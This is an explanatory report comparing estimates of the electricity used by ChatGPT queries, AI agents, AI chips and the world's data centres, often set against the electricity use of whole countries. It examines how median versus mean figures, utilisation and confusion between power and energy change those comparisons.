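Elsworth and colleagues also report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. This implies about 8 Wh per prompt in May 2024, well above the 2.9 Wh BestBrokers was using for ChatGPT at the time. That figure may therefore have been less exaggerated in 2024 than it looks now, at least if ChatGPT was no more efficient than Gemini.

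### The March 2026 total recalculated

The table below applies each figure to the same 1.17 trillion queries.

| Source | Wh per query | What the figure describes | What it counts | ChatGPT total (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestBrokers, from the Rhode Island lab | 18.9 | 1,000-token answer from GPT-5 | Servers and cooling | 22.15 |
| De Vries, 2023 | 2.9 | 2,000-token answer from GPT-3.5 | Servers only | 3.4 |
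| Jegham and colleagues | 0.42 | 300-token answer from GPT-4o | Servers and cooling | 0.49 |
| Altman | 0.34 | "Average" ChatGPT query | Not stated | 0.40 |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 | 500-token answer from GPT-4o | Servers and cooling | 0.35 |
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 | Median Gemini text prompt | Servers, idle machines and cooling | 0.28 |

At Altman's 0.34 Wh per query, ChatGPT would use about 0.4 TWh a year, 56 times less than BestBrokers' total. That is a little less than the Faroe Islands use (0.48 TWh) and about half as much as Belize or the Maldives (0.85 TWh each), according to Ember's data. It would still be more than Gibraltar, Grenada, Dominica, Samoa or the British Virgin Islands use, all of which BestBrokers placed below 0.227 TWh in 2024. The comparison changes from "more than Slovenia" to "almost as much as the Faroe Islands" even though both estimates assume the same number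 of users and queries.

The four lowest figures agree well, but they are not four independent measurements of ChatGPT. Only Google's is based on a published measurement, and Google measured a different product. The other three describe GPT-4o or whichever model OpenAI was running in June 2025, but by March 2026 ChatGPT ran on the GPT-5 series.

### Why a typical query is not an average query

A low figure for a typical query can also be misleading, because only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by the number of queries. Suppose nine people ask a chatbot short questions that use 0.3 Wh each, and a tenth gives it a long problem that uses 10 Wh. The median, or middle value, is 0.3 Wh. The total is 12.7 Wh, so the mean is 1.27 Wh, about four times the median.

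Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. These prompts are either very long or sent to models running on underused machines. The median is sensible for describing a typical user's impact, which was their aim. But a comparison between a whole service and a country has to count the energy-intensive prompts, and Google hasn't published the mean.

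Google also calculates its median in an unusual way. The researchers ranked the models behind the Gemini app by average energy per prompt, then reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. If Google moves enough traffic to a smaller model, that model can end up handling the middle prompt, and the reported median will drop suddenly even if the heaviest use hasn't changed. This could explain some of the 33-fold fall.

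Garland and Heneghan, of Griffith University, estimated the gap between the median and mean energy per request. They simulated six kinds of request, from ordinary chat to deep problem solving, with lengths drawn from distributions in which most requests are short and a few are very long. They calculated the energy each would use on four plausible large-model designs. The median request used 0.297 Wh, in line with the published figures, although they hadn't adjusted the simulation to match them. The mean was 0.797 Wh, 2.7 times as high. The most demanding 10% of requests used 58% of the electricity, and the top 1% used 23%.

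| Kind of request | Median (Wh) | Mean (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Long document | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Code completion | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Answer based on retrieved documents | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| Deep problem solving | 2.42 | 5.46 |

Counting the prompts that people type also misses some of the model's runs, because one prompt may start several, for example to search for information and then summarise it. In the paper's scenario for present-day use at a university, the model runs 1.13 times per visible prompt. Multiplying all those runs by the median captures only a third of the electricity, and multiplying only the visible prompts by the median gives a total 3.4 times too low. In a scenario for 2030 with heavy use of automated tools, the prompt-based total is 15 times too low.

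These factors depend on an assumed mix of tasks. Ordinary chat makes up only 20 to 40% of requests in the modeled university, and reasoning and deep problem solving together make up at least 14%. Demanding tasks are probably a smaller share of ChatGPT requests, which would bring the mean closer to the median. The simulation's estimates of computing speed are better supported, since 12 of 13 test cases came within a factor of two of published measurements.

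At the simulated mean of 0.797 Wh, ChatGPT's 1.17 trillion queries would use 0.93 TWh, slightly more than Belize or the Maldives uses. With the full correction factor of 3.4, the total would be about 1.2 TWh, slightly more than Barbados uses. Both totals are two to three times the total at Altman's figure and roughly a twentieth of BestBrokers' total.

### Long inputs, reasoning and agents

Some requests use far more energy than any of the averages above. Epoch AI estimated that a GPT-4o query with 10,000 tokens of input, about the length of a long magazine article, takes around 2.5 Wh, and one with 100,000 tokens almost 40 Wh. Energy use climbs steeply because the model relates every token of the input to every other, so doubling a very long input roughly quadruples the work. The model does this work once for an uploaded document, not again for every follow-up question, and newer designs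 may have reduced it.

Bahi's reference value for a reasoning answer is 4.7 Wh, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates behind it come from the Rhode Island group, so it isn't an independent check on the 18.9 Wh figure. Even so, if every ChatGPT prompt needed a reasoning answer at 4.7 Wh, the March 2026 total would be 5.5 TWh, a quarter of the BestBrokers figure.

The largest figures are for AI agents, which carry out a job in many steps and use tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Each step is a new call to the model, which must process the record of the job so far. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that 94.8% of the tokens they processed were text the model had already read. The amount of text carried from step to step grew 5.3-fold over a session.

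Servers store their earlier work on this text, so reading it again takes less energy than reading it the first time. How much less is unknown, because no provider discloses it. One estimate in Bahi's database puts fresh input at 390 Wh per million tokens, and another analyst uses a range of 1% to 25% of the energy of fresh input for re-reading. The re-reading alone would then take between 4 and 92 Wh in a million-token session with the share of re-reading found in the study.

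Bahi estimates that one task delegated to a coding agent uses 150 Wh, with a range of 60 to 290, and that a developer's full day with such agents uses 2,150 Wh. He describes these as the least certain values in the database. They are based on the usage logs of two people, and both analysts calculated the energy from token counts rather than metering it.

The IEA's estimates, which Our World in Data reports, are lower, at about 1.1 Wh for a standard request to an agent and 50 Wh for one with reasoning. They cover only the GPUs, which matters more for agents than for chat because the GPU is mostly idle while an agent runs a program or tests its code, but the rest of the computer is busy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured coding agents on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and found that metering the GPU alone missed about 44% of the energy. If the same share applied to the IEA's agents, the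 50 Wh would become about 90 Wh, not counting cooling.

Splitting a job into steps doesn't always increase energy use this much. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) cites measurements by Panigrahy and Tyagi, who found that agents used about four times as much energy per successfully completed goal as a single model call on the same tasks. An agent used less energy than the single call when it could call a tool instead of generating a long text. Bahi's 150 Wh is 440 times his value for a short chat answer mainly because people give coding agents much bigger jobs.

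A few such jobs can change the average. If a short answer takes 0.34 Wh and an agent's task 150 Wh, one agent task in every 440 prompts doubles the mean. One prompt in eight would have to start an agent's task for the mean to reach BestBrokers' 18.9 Wh. That seems far too many for ChatGPT's 900 million users in March 2026, but it is possible for a service that programmers use all day. A total for ChatGPT's chat answers therefore can't stand in for OpenAI's other products, let alone for AI as a whole.

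Bahi's figures also show that the number of queries is a poor measure of energy use once people use agents. A billion people who each delegated one task a day to an agent would use about 55 TWh a year, two and a half times BestBrokers' total for ChatGPT, with less than a third as many prompts. Efficiency improvements reduce the energy each task needs, but nobody knows whether they will offset this growth. Garland and Heneghan calculate that, in their heavy-use scenario, AI energy use at a university of 20,000 students would rise from 17 megawatt-hours a year in 2026 to 287 in 2030. Preventing that rise would require cutting the energy used per task to about a seventeenth of what it is now.

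## Estimates built from counts of AI chips

The chips that run AI models come from a handful of manufacturers, and an analyst who can count them doesn't need to know what people ask a chatbot. The count also takes in training, experiments and agents. The formula for a single data centre then applies to every AI chip in the world:

**TWh per year = devices made × rated power in kilowatts × utilisation rate × PUE × 8,760 hours ÷ 1 billion**

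A million chips with a rated power of 700 watts would draw 0.7 GW at full load. At a utilisation rate of 65% and a PUE of 1.2, they would average 0.55 GW and use 4.8 TWh a year, somewhat less than Luxembourg uses. This estimate leaves out the rest of each server and assumes that all the chips are running, though some may be in warehouses or in buildings that still have no grid connection.

### Google and Ireland in 2023

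The comparison with Ireland comes from a hypothetical case in which a model like ChatGPT answers every Google search. *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a commentary in the energy journal Joule, used SemiAnalysis' estimate that Google would need 512,821 Nvidia servers with eight A100 chips each. At 6.5 kilowatts per server, they would draw 3.3 GW and use 29.2 TWh a year. De Vries wrote that in this worst case Google's AI alone could use as much electricity as Ireland, which he put at 29.3 TWh a year. New Street Research estimated that about 400,000 servers would be enough, which would use 22.8 TWh a year.

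He didn't expect it to happen soon. The servers would cost about $100 billion, or $33 billion a year over three years, while he estimated Google's yearly operating profit from search at $42 billion. Nvidia couldn't have supplied them quickly either, since analysts expected it to deliver 100,000 AI servers in the whole of 2023.

The 29.2 TWh estimate also assumes that the servers run at full load all year and need no cooling. At 65% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2, the total falls by 22% to about 23 TWh, well below Ireland's electricity use, because the lower utilisation reduces the total more than cooling raises it.

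The scenario soon became outdated. It implies 8.9 Wh per search at 9 billion searches a day. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) calculates that answering all conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year, which is less than a seventh of the 2023 figure and less than Luxembourg uses.

Headlines left out most of the caveats. The "soon" in the headline of TNW's *Google's AI could soon consume as much electricity as Ireland, study finds* (2023) contradicts the body of the article, which calls the scenario "entirely hypothetical" and gives de Vries' view that such rapid adoption was unlikely.

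### The projection for 2027

De Vries considered Nvidia's sales a more realistic guide than the Google scenario. The 100,000 servers expected in 2023 would use 5.7 to 8.9 TWh a year at full load, which he called "almost negligible" compared with the 205 TWh he cited for all data centres. By 2027, he wrote, Nvidia could be shipping 1.5 million servers. These would use 85.4 TWh a year if each drew 6.5 kilowatts, like a server with A100 chips, or 134 TWh if each drew 10.2 kilowatts, like a server with the newer H100 chips.

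He warned that real servers would run below full load, which would lower the result, and that cooling would raise it. Applying 65% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2 here too gives 67 to 105 TWh.

Press coverage compared this projection with the electricity use of the Netherlands, Argentina and Sweden. In the commentary, de Vries named only Ireland. DCD's *AI data centers could use more electricity than the Netherlands by 2027* gives the full range. Popular Science's *AI could consume as much energy as Argentina annually by 2027* reports that consumption "could top 134 TWh", although 134 TWh is the highest figure in the range. The lower end, 85 TWh, is about what Finland uses.

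A less obvious limitation lowers the estimate. The 1.5 million servers are Nvidia's shipments for 2027 alone, so the projection leaves out every server the company sold earlier and every chip from its competitors. The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, more than the 134 TWh at the top of the projected range for 2027, although the IEA's figure covers more equipment. Readers of the commentary often mistook the 134 TWh for an alarmist figure or a forecast of AI's total use.

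### Counting chips at TSMC

Nvidia doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes, and its suppliers have to keep their customers' orders confidential. De Vries-Gao's second Joule commentary, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), therefore estimates production from the supply chain's bottleneck. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, joins each AI processor to its memory in a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). The parts sit on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that TSMC cuts from a wafer 300 millimetres across. De Vries-Gao uses the number of wafers and the size of the interposer to calculate how many chips TSMC could have finished, and compares this to working out how many business cards a stack of paper will yield.

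Analysts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. TSMC told investors that capacity had more than doubled but still couldn't meet demand, so de Vries-Gao could treat capacity as output. Analysts also estimated that Nvidia and its competitor AMD used 52% of the wafers in 2023 and 58% in 2024. The table gives his combined figures for the two years and the power of each chip family calculated from them.

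| Chip family | Wafers | Chips per wafer | Chips made (millions) | Rated power per chip (watts) | Total rated power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere | 27,642 | 28 | 0.77 | 400 | 0.31 |
| Nvidia Hopper | 142,701 | 29 | 4.14 | 700 | 2.90 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 43,000 | 7 | 0.30 | 700 | 0.21 |
| AMD MI200 | 10,442 | 16 | 0.17 | 500 | 0.08 |
| AMD MI300 | 32,774 | 12 | 0.39 | 750 | 0.29 |

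The almost 5.8 million chips have a combined rated power of 3.8 GW, the total de Vries-Gao reports. Hopper chips account for three-quarters of that power, so the weakest guesses in the table have little effect on the total. For example, he assumed seven Blackwell chips per wafer because production was going badly, while Morgan Stanley's analysts expected fourteen. Using their figure would add 0.2 GW.

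Nvidia's share is 5.2 million chips in two years. This is more than the 4.1 million needed for the 2023 Google scenario, so the supply obstacle de Vries described ended at about the time Nvidia expanded production.

The method works only while packaging capacity limits the number of AI chips produced. According to the IEA, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the kind that AI chips need, began to limit server production in late 2025 and could last until at least late 2027. If TSMC can package more chips than there is memory for, an estimate based on its capacity will be too high.

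### From 3.8 GW to 82 TWh

The 3.8 GW covers only Nvidia's and AMD's chips, without the servers around them or the buildings. De Vries-Gao added the missing parts in steps:

| Step | Nvidia and AMD | All CoWoS chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at rated power | 3.8 GW | 6.7 GW |
| Whole servers at rated power (79% more) | 6.8 GW | 12.0 GW |
| At 65% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2 | 5.3 GW | 9.4 GW |
| Over a year (× 8.76) | 46 TWh | 82 TWh |

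By this estimate, the chips made in 2023 and 2024 would use 46 to 82 TWh over the whole of 2025. That is comparable to the yearly electricity consumption of Switzerland, Austria or Finland, and is 11 to 20% of the 415 TWh that the IEA estimated for all data centres in 2024. The estimate excludes chips made after 2024.

In a sensitivity analysis, de Vries-Gao changed his assumptions by set percentages and found that utilisation and PUE affected the result most, because both multiply the entire total. A 10% change in either moves the total by 10%, while a 10% change in the number of Blackwell chips moves it by about half a per cent. He considered utilisation rates from 55 to 75% and PUEs from 1.1 to 1.3. Combining the extremes gives 36 to 58 TWh for Nvidia and AMD, and 64 to 102 TWh for all the chips.

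A bigger uncertainty is which chips to count. Including the 43% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity that went to customers other than Nvidia and AMD, mainly for chips such as Google's own, raises the estimate from 46 to 82 TWh. The makers of these chips don't publish their size or power, so de Vries-Gao assumed they use as much power per wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's. This assumption adds 76% to the total, far more than any plausible change in utilisation or PUE.

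The utilisation rate is also less straightforward than it looks, because a server that is doing nothing still draws power. The IEA, whose own model starts from server shipments, calculates a server's average draw like this:

**Average power = idle power + utilisation rate × (maximum power − idle power)**

Here the utilisation rate is the share of computing capacity in use, not the share of rated power. Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts at most and 2 when idle. If it is busy 65% of the time, it averages 7.2 kilowatts, or 72% of the maximum. Multiplying 10 by 65% would give only 6.5, because that leaves out the power the server draws when idle. The IEA notes that the most an AI server draws in operation differs from its rated power. It is usually lower, and correcting for that reduces the estimate, which partly offsets the increase from including idle power.

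### Other counts of the same chips

Epoch AI counted chips using the financial documents of the five largest makers, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It multiplied the number of chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the servers, networking, cooling and other overheads. This gave about 30 GW for the end of 2025, assuming every chip was running at full load.

De Vries-Gao estimated 23 GW for the same date by assuming that TSMC would double its capacity again in 2025. His figure assumes 65% utilisation and would be 35 GW at full load, within a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because his total implies about 16 GW of chips and an overhead multiplier of 2.15, while Epoch AI's implies 12 GW of chips and a larger multiplier. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a later Epoch AI guide, states that less than half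 of an AI data centre's power reaches the chips, which is consistent with both multipliers.

Projections from chip supply diverge much more. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites research by the think tank RAND that AI data centres may need 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030. The 2027 figure is plausible. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can supply enough memory for about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, and adding two years at that rate to Epoch AI's 30 GW would give 80 GW. Reaching 327 GW would then take more than 80 GW of new capacity in each of the next three years. 327 GW is 63% of the average power draw of the United States, though the ITU compares these figures to the power capacity of states like California.

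### Testing the Ireland claim of 2025

De Vries-Gao compared AI's electricity use with Ireland's again in 2025, this time using chips that had already been made. He wrote that the Nvidia and AMD chips produced in 2023 and 2024, with a combined rated power of 3.8 GW, could consume more electricity in 2025 than a country such as Ireland. They would use 33 TWh if they ran at rated power all year, or 26 TWh at the 65% utilisation and PUE of 1.2 that he assumed.

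His chart uses Ireland's electricity consumption in 2023. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, recorded 30.6 TWh of metered consumption that year, according to Social Justice Ireland's *Metered Electricity Consumption 2023*. Consumption rose to 31.9 TWh in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres accounted for more than fifth of Ireland's electricity usage* (2025).

| Figure for Ireland | TWh | Chips at rated power (33 TWh) | Chips at 65% and PUE 1.2 (26 TWh) |
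|---|---|---|---|
| CSO metered consumption, 2023 | 30.6 | More than Ireland | Less |
| CSO metered consumption, 2024 | 31.9 | More than Ireland | Less |
| EIA net consumption, 2023 | 32.3 | More than Ireland | Less |
| CSO gross supply, 2023 | 35 | Less | Less |
| Ember electricity demand, 2025 | 38 | Less | Less |

The claim holds only if the chips run at full power all year and Ireland's figure excludes grid losses. Even then, it compares AI in 2025 with Ireland in 2023 or 2024. Subtracting Ireland's 7% grid losses from Ember's 2025 figure leaves about 35 TWh, still more than the chips would use at full power. At a PUE of 1.2, the chips would need a utilisation rate of about 77% to match even Ireland's 2023 metered figure, and that rate is slightly above the top of de Vries-Gao's range.

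De Vries-Gao made the comparison with Ireland at the wrong step of his calculation, but the broader conclusion still holds. Chips can't run without servers, and with whole servers included, the same Nvidia and AMD hardware would use 46 TWh, more than any of the figures for Ireland.

### Year-end power and a year's use

AI hardware could be drawing 23 GW of power by the end of 2025, but writers often treated this as the amount used during the year. Tech Monitor reported that AI's share of data centre consumption could reach 49%, "equating to 23GW", and called this nearly double the energy consumption of the Netherlands. The 49% is 201 TWh, the energy used by running at 23 GW for a full year, divided by the 415 TWh that data centres used in 2024. De Vries-Gao had made nearly the same comparison himself, writing that 23 GW approached half of data centres' consumption in 2024.

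But only part of this hardware was in place in January. If its power draw rose steadily from 9.4 GW at the start of the year to 23 GW at the end, the average was 16.2 GW and the year's electricity use was 142 TWh. That is 29% of the 485 TWh that the IEA estimates for all data centres in 2025. Treating the year-end figure as the year's average overstates AI's use by about 40%, and the error is larger when companies install chips faster.

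VU Amsterdam, De Vries-Gao's own university, made a different mistake with the same paper. Its *AI rapidly on its way to becoming the largest energy consumer* (2025) equated 9.4 GW with the Netherlands' entire electricity consumption. Over a year, 9.4 GW comes to 82 TWh, but the Netherlands uses a little over 100 TWh, going by Tech Monitor's statement that 23 GW is nearly double Dutch consumption. De Vries-Gao had compared the 82 TWh with consumers smaller than the Netherlands.

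### Average and peak power

A country's peak demand, the most power it draws at any one moment, is well above its average demand. The Netherlands averages about 12 GW, based on Tech Monitor's ratio, but peaks at 19 GW, according to Epoch AI. AI hardware drawing 23 GW therefore uses nearly twice the Dutch average but only 1.2 times the Dutch peak.

Mixing power and energy doesn't always produce a false statement. *Lack of big tech transparency hides reality of data center environmental costs*, an article on the environmental news site EHN, says that data centres' demand of 47.4 GW in 2024 was more than the UK's annual electricity use. This compares a rate with an amount, but data centres did use more, because 47.4 GW is 415 TWh spread evenly over a year and the UK's 321 TWh spread the same way is 37 GW. A reader who compared 47.4 GW with Britain's peak demand of about 45 GW would conclude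 that data centres and the UK used almost the same amount of electricity.

A comparison with a country's peak demand can also turn into a comparison with its yearly total when writers repeat it. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a plan with Nvidia for up to 10 GW of data centres. Fengqi You, an energy-systems engineer at Cornell University, told Fortune that 10 GW was more than the peak demand of Switzerland or Portugal and that 17 GW was like powering both (Roytburg 2025, *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York*). Elsewhere, the same article described this as "the total electricity demand" of the two countries. Computing's *Sam Altman's planned AI datacentres will consume more power than entire countries* described it as their total energy consumption, which would normally include petrol and heating gas.

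Roytburg also wrote that the Texas grid typically runs at around 80 GW, and quoted a computer scientist who put OpenAI's plans at about 20% of that. But the record peak in Texas is 85 GW, according to the IEA, so the typical load must be lower than 80 GW, and 17 GW of constant demand would be more than 20% of it.

Comparisons with cities have the same problem. The article's 10 GW for New York City is a summer figure, and its 5 GW for San Diego is from a heat wave in 2024. Most of the data centres didn't exist yet, and nobody expects them to draw 17 GW day and night. If they drew that much, they would use far more electricity in a year than the two cities, which spend most of the year well below their peaks.

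### Announced capacity and consumption

The 17 GW was planned capacity. Tangermann's *OpenAI's New Data Centers Will Draw More Power*, an article on the news site Futurism, adds the 10 GW agreed with Nvidia to about 7 GW from Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme with the software company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) describes those 7 GW as a pipeline to be built over three years. Roytburg's phrase "additional projects totaling 17 gigawatts" left it unclear whether the 17 GW included the 10 GW, and Computing wrote of "another 17 gigawatts" on top of the 10, which makes 27. Tangermann's headline attributes the comparison with New York to Altman, but the article's quotes from him are about computing and include no comparison.

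By April 2026, Stargate had 0.3 GW operating at Abilene, Texas, and six more American sites under construction, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI expects the programme to exceed 9 GW by 2029. Which country OpenAI's plans match depends on which of these figures is used. The table converts the figures using the IEA's finding that the world's data centres use about 48% of their installed capacity on average. AI sites may well use a larger share.

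| What the figure counts | Capacity (GW) | TWh a year | Nearest match in Ember's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced sites at full load | 17 | 149 | Just below Iraq (157) |
| All announced sites at 48% | 17 | 71 | Below Venezuela (80) |
| Stargate in April 2026 at full load | 0.3 | 2.6 | Between Barbados (1.1) and Luxembourg (6.7) |
| Stargate in April 2026 at 48% | 0.3 | 1.3 | Slightly above Barbados (1.1) |

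The last two rows cover only Stargate, and OpenAI also runs its models in other data centres, so its total consumption is higher. The rows are included only to show how much an announcement can differ from actual electricity use.

*IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, notes that 140 data centres proposed in Britain could together require 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. The comparison is consistent, since both figures describe a maximum. However, it assumes that developers will build all 140 and run them at full power at the same time, which is doubtful.

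Texas shows that such totals are a poor guide to future use. There, large projects waiting for a grid connection, mostly data centres, totalled 63 GW in December 2024, 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW in January 2026, which is 2.7 times the state's record demand. The IEA warns that pipelines alone are unreliable, because only a limited and uncertain share of the projects may go ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition and other concerns blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion.

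Even the sites that open take time to reach their stated capacity. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, operators install servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. A gigawatt figure in a press release could therefore refer to the connection, the finished building or the servers inside it, and only the figure for the servers is close to what the site will use.

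## Estimates for all data centres, now and in 2030

Four estimates put the electricity used by the world's data centres in 2025 at 362, 447, 485 and 788 TWh. The lowest is somewhat more than the United Kingdom uses in a year, and the highest is about what Brazil uses. Many comparisons between AI and a country start from one of these totals, because analysts have been estimating data centres' electricity use for much longer than AI's.

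### How analysts build a total

One method starts with equipment sales. Market research firms track how many servers manufacturers ship, and an analyst adds up those still in service and converts them to yearly electricity use in the same way as a count of AI chips. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, uses this method for American data centres, as the IEA does for the world. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) describes the Berkeley Lab's assumptions for the largest operators. The lab assumes that their servers run at full power for 48.8% of the hours in a year and draw 34.2% of full power for the rest, an average of 66%.

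A second method is to add up the power capacity of every known data centre and multiply the total by a load factor, the average share of that capacity that the buildings draw. S&P Global, a financial data company, works this way, and the Energy Institute uses its figures. The result depends heavily on the load factor. Gartner's 104 GW for the world's data centres in 2025 would give 592 TWh at a load factor of 65% and 638 TWh at 70%, compared with Gartner's own estimate of 447 TWh.

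Satellite images can confirm that a data centre exists and show how large its roof is, but they don't show how much electricity it uses, so a study that relies on them still has to assume a load factor.

Structure Research (2026), a firm that studies the data centre industry, drew on the environmental reports of 33 data centre providers and nine large cloud companies to estimate that data centres used 362 TWh in 2025. This is the lowest of the four totals, possibly because it leaves out ordinary companies' own server rooms.

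### The world total and its matching country

Our World in Data matches the IEA's 485 TWh to Germany's annual electricity generation. By electricity demand in Ember's data, the closest country is France, at 477 TWh. Germany's demand is 520 TWh, more than it generates, because it imports more electricity than it exports. Germany is also a close match for consumption if grid losses and power stations' own use are left out. Subtracting 7% for the two together would reduce Ember's figure to 484 TWh.

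The Energy Institute's total of 788 TWh is 62% higher than the IEA's, and the country with the closest electricity use is Brazil, at roughly 760 TWh in 2024. Our World in Data attributes much of the 303 TWh gap to cryptocurrency mining, which the Energy Institute includes and the IEA excludes. Mining uses an estimated 150 to 200 TWh, or between half and two-thirds of the gap. Without it, the Energy Institute's total would be 588 to 638 TWh, and the closest country would be South Korea.

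| What the total counts | TWh in 2025 | Nearest country in Ember's data |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres (IEA) | 155 | Iraq (157) |
| All data centres (IEA) | 485 | France (477) |
| All data centres plus cryptocurrency mining (IEA, with 150 to 200 TWh added) | 635 to 685 | South Korea (625) |
| All data centres plus cryptocurrency mining (Energy Institute) | 788 | Brazil (about 760) |

The first three rows use the IEA's estimates for the same year, so the matching country changes from Iraq to South Korea only because the scope changes. The remaining difference of 100 to 150 TWh between the last two rows comes from different methods. Neither organisation has published enough detail to explain it fully, but a higher load factor in S&P Global's estimate could account for all of it.

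The two estimates already differed in 2020, when the Energy Institute's was 411 TWh and the IEA's was 270 TWh. The date at which data centres overtook a country therefore also depends on the source. *Data centers use more power in the US* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that global demand grew by 59% between 2022 and 2025, which implies about 496 TWh in 2022. By the Energy Institute's count, data centres were already using more electricity in 2022 than the IEA gives for 2025.

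Data centres' share of world electricity varies less, but it also depends on which world total is used. The IEA's 485 TWh for data centres is 1.5% of Ember's world total, which includes grid losses, and 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh that the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* gives for consumption in 2025. An earlier IEA forecast for the same year, reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, was 28,200 TWh. The 400 TWh revision is more than four-fifths of the electricity that all data centres use.

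### The United States

Estimates for American data centres range more widely still, from 82 to 313 TWh, though they cover different years and different sets of buildings.

| Source | Period | TWh | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | 2023 | 176 | All data centres |
| Guidi and colleagues (2024) | September 2023 to August 2024 | 193 | 2,132 data centres, without cryptocurrency mining |
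| IEA | 2024 | about 200 | All data centres, without cryptocurrency mining |
| Energy Institute | 2025 | 313 | All data centres, probably with cryptocurrency mining |
| Guidi and colleagues (2026) | May 2024 to April 2025 | 82 (68 to 99) | 403 of the largest sites |

Berkeley Lab's figure was 4.4% of American consumption in 2023, according to Bahi. The 176 TWh and 313 TWh figures come from different methods, so only some of the 78% rise between them over two years is real growth. Our World in Data puts data centres at about 5% of American electricity, or roughly 225 TWh on Ember's national figure for 2025, which would make the two-year rise closer to 30%.

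McCarthy writes that American data centres used more electricity in 2025 than Australia, Italy, Spain or the United Kingdom generated. Britain imports a good deal of its power, but the comparison also holds for its consumption. The data centres used 313 TWh, while EIA puts British net consumption at about 289 TWh. Ember's figure for British demand is higher, at 321 TWh, but net consumption is the better match for a data centre total.

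### The Harvard-led study of 403 sites

The lowest American figure comes from the *Nature Sustainability* study, published in November 2026, whose findings *Newsweek* compared with Finland and Venezuela. The study covers hyperscale data centres, defined by their operator, a capacity in the tens of megawatts and their appearance in aerial images.

Edwards wrote that the researchers identified the sites using satellite imagery. Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, likewise recalls that with no public list available, "we went looking from above". The methods section of the preprint describes a more ordinary beginning:

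1. The team acquired a list of 675 hyperscale sites from Baxtel, a company that sells information about data centres. Baxtel collects it from news reports, operators, site audits and satellite images.
2. They placed each address on a map of building outlines and examined aerial images for large uniform buildings and electrical equipment. This left 403 sites whose floor area they could establish.
3. Baxtel had the power capacity of 397 of these. For the other six, a statistical model estimated capacity from floor area, climate and grid region. Leaving those six out lowers the total by only 1%.
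4. They multiplied each site's capacity by 8,760 hours and by a load factor.

The researchers therefore used the images mainly to check the list, and most of the estimate comes from a commercial database. The 403 sites have an average capacity of 39.9 MW, or 16.1 GW together, and would use 141 TWh a year at full load. At the researchers' central load factor of 0.58, the sites would use 82 TWh.

Nobody outside the companies knows the true load factor, so the researchers used four values. Capacity here means the most a whole site can draw, including cooling on the hottest day, a safety margin and room for more servers. Sites therefore draw a smaller share of their capacity than servers do, and applying Berkeley Lab's 66% for servers to a whole site would probably overstate its electricity use. A separate check using local PUE values gave an average load factor of 0.59, close to the central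 case.

| Load factor | TWh a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 68 | Ordinary servers, in sites designed around the servers' rated power |
| 0.58 | 82 | Ordinary servers, in sites designed around their measured maximum |
| 0.663 | 93 | Berkeley Lab's server figure applied to the whole site |
| 0.70 | 99 | Sites with a large share of AI training |

The IEA's average for data centres worldwide is also 48%, which matches the lowest case.

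An earlier draft, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), estimated that the sites used "at least 2.10%" of American electricity. The later preprint gives 1.8%, with a range of 1.5 to 2.2%, and no longer describes the total as a minimum. Guidi and colleagues probably lowered the load factor, since a load factor of 0.663 gives a figure close to 2.1%. The journal version kept the range of 68 to 99 TWh but lowered the estimate of carbon emissions by more than 40%.

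The total also omits 272 of the 675 sites on the original list. Guidi and colleagues compared their result with the IEA's estimates, which imply that hyperscale sites used about 120 TWh in 2024. Their sample accounts for 56 to 82% of that, depending on the load factor. A figure for all American hyperscale sites could therefore be about 50% higher than the one in the headlines.

### States or countries

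The preprint compares the sites' electricity use only with that of American states. Texas uses 475 TWh a year, California 251 and Florida 248. The preprint describes the sites' total as comparable to that of Indiana, Michigan or Tennessee, which each use about 100 TWh. Dominici is more careful, writing that the *upper* estimate approaches those three. The only country she mentions is Denmark, for its carbon emissions.

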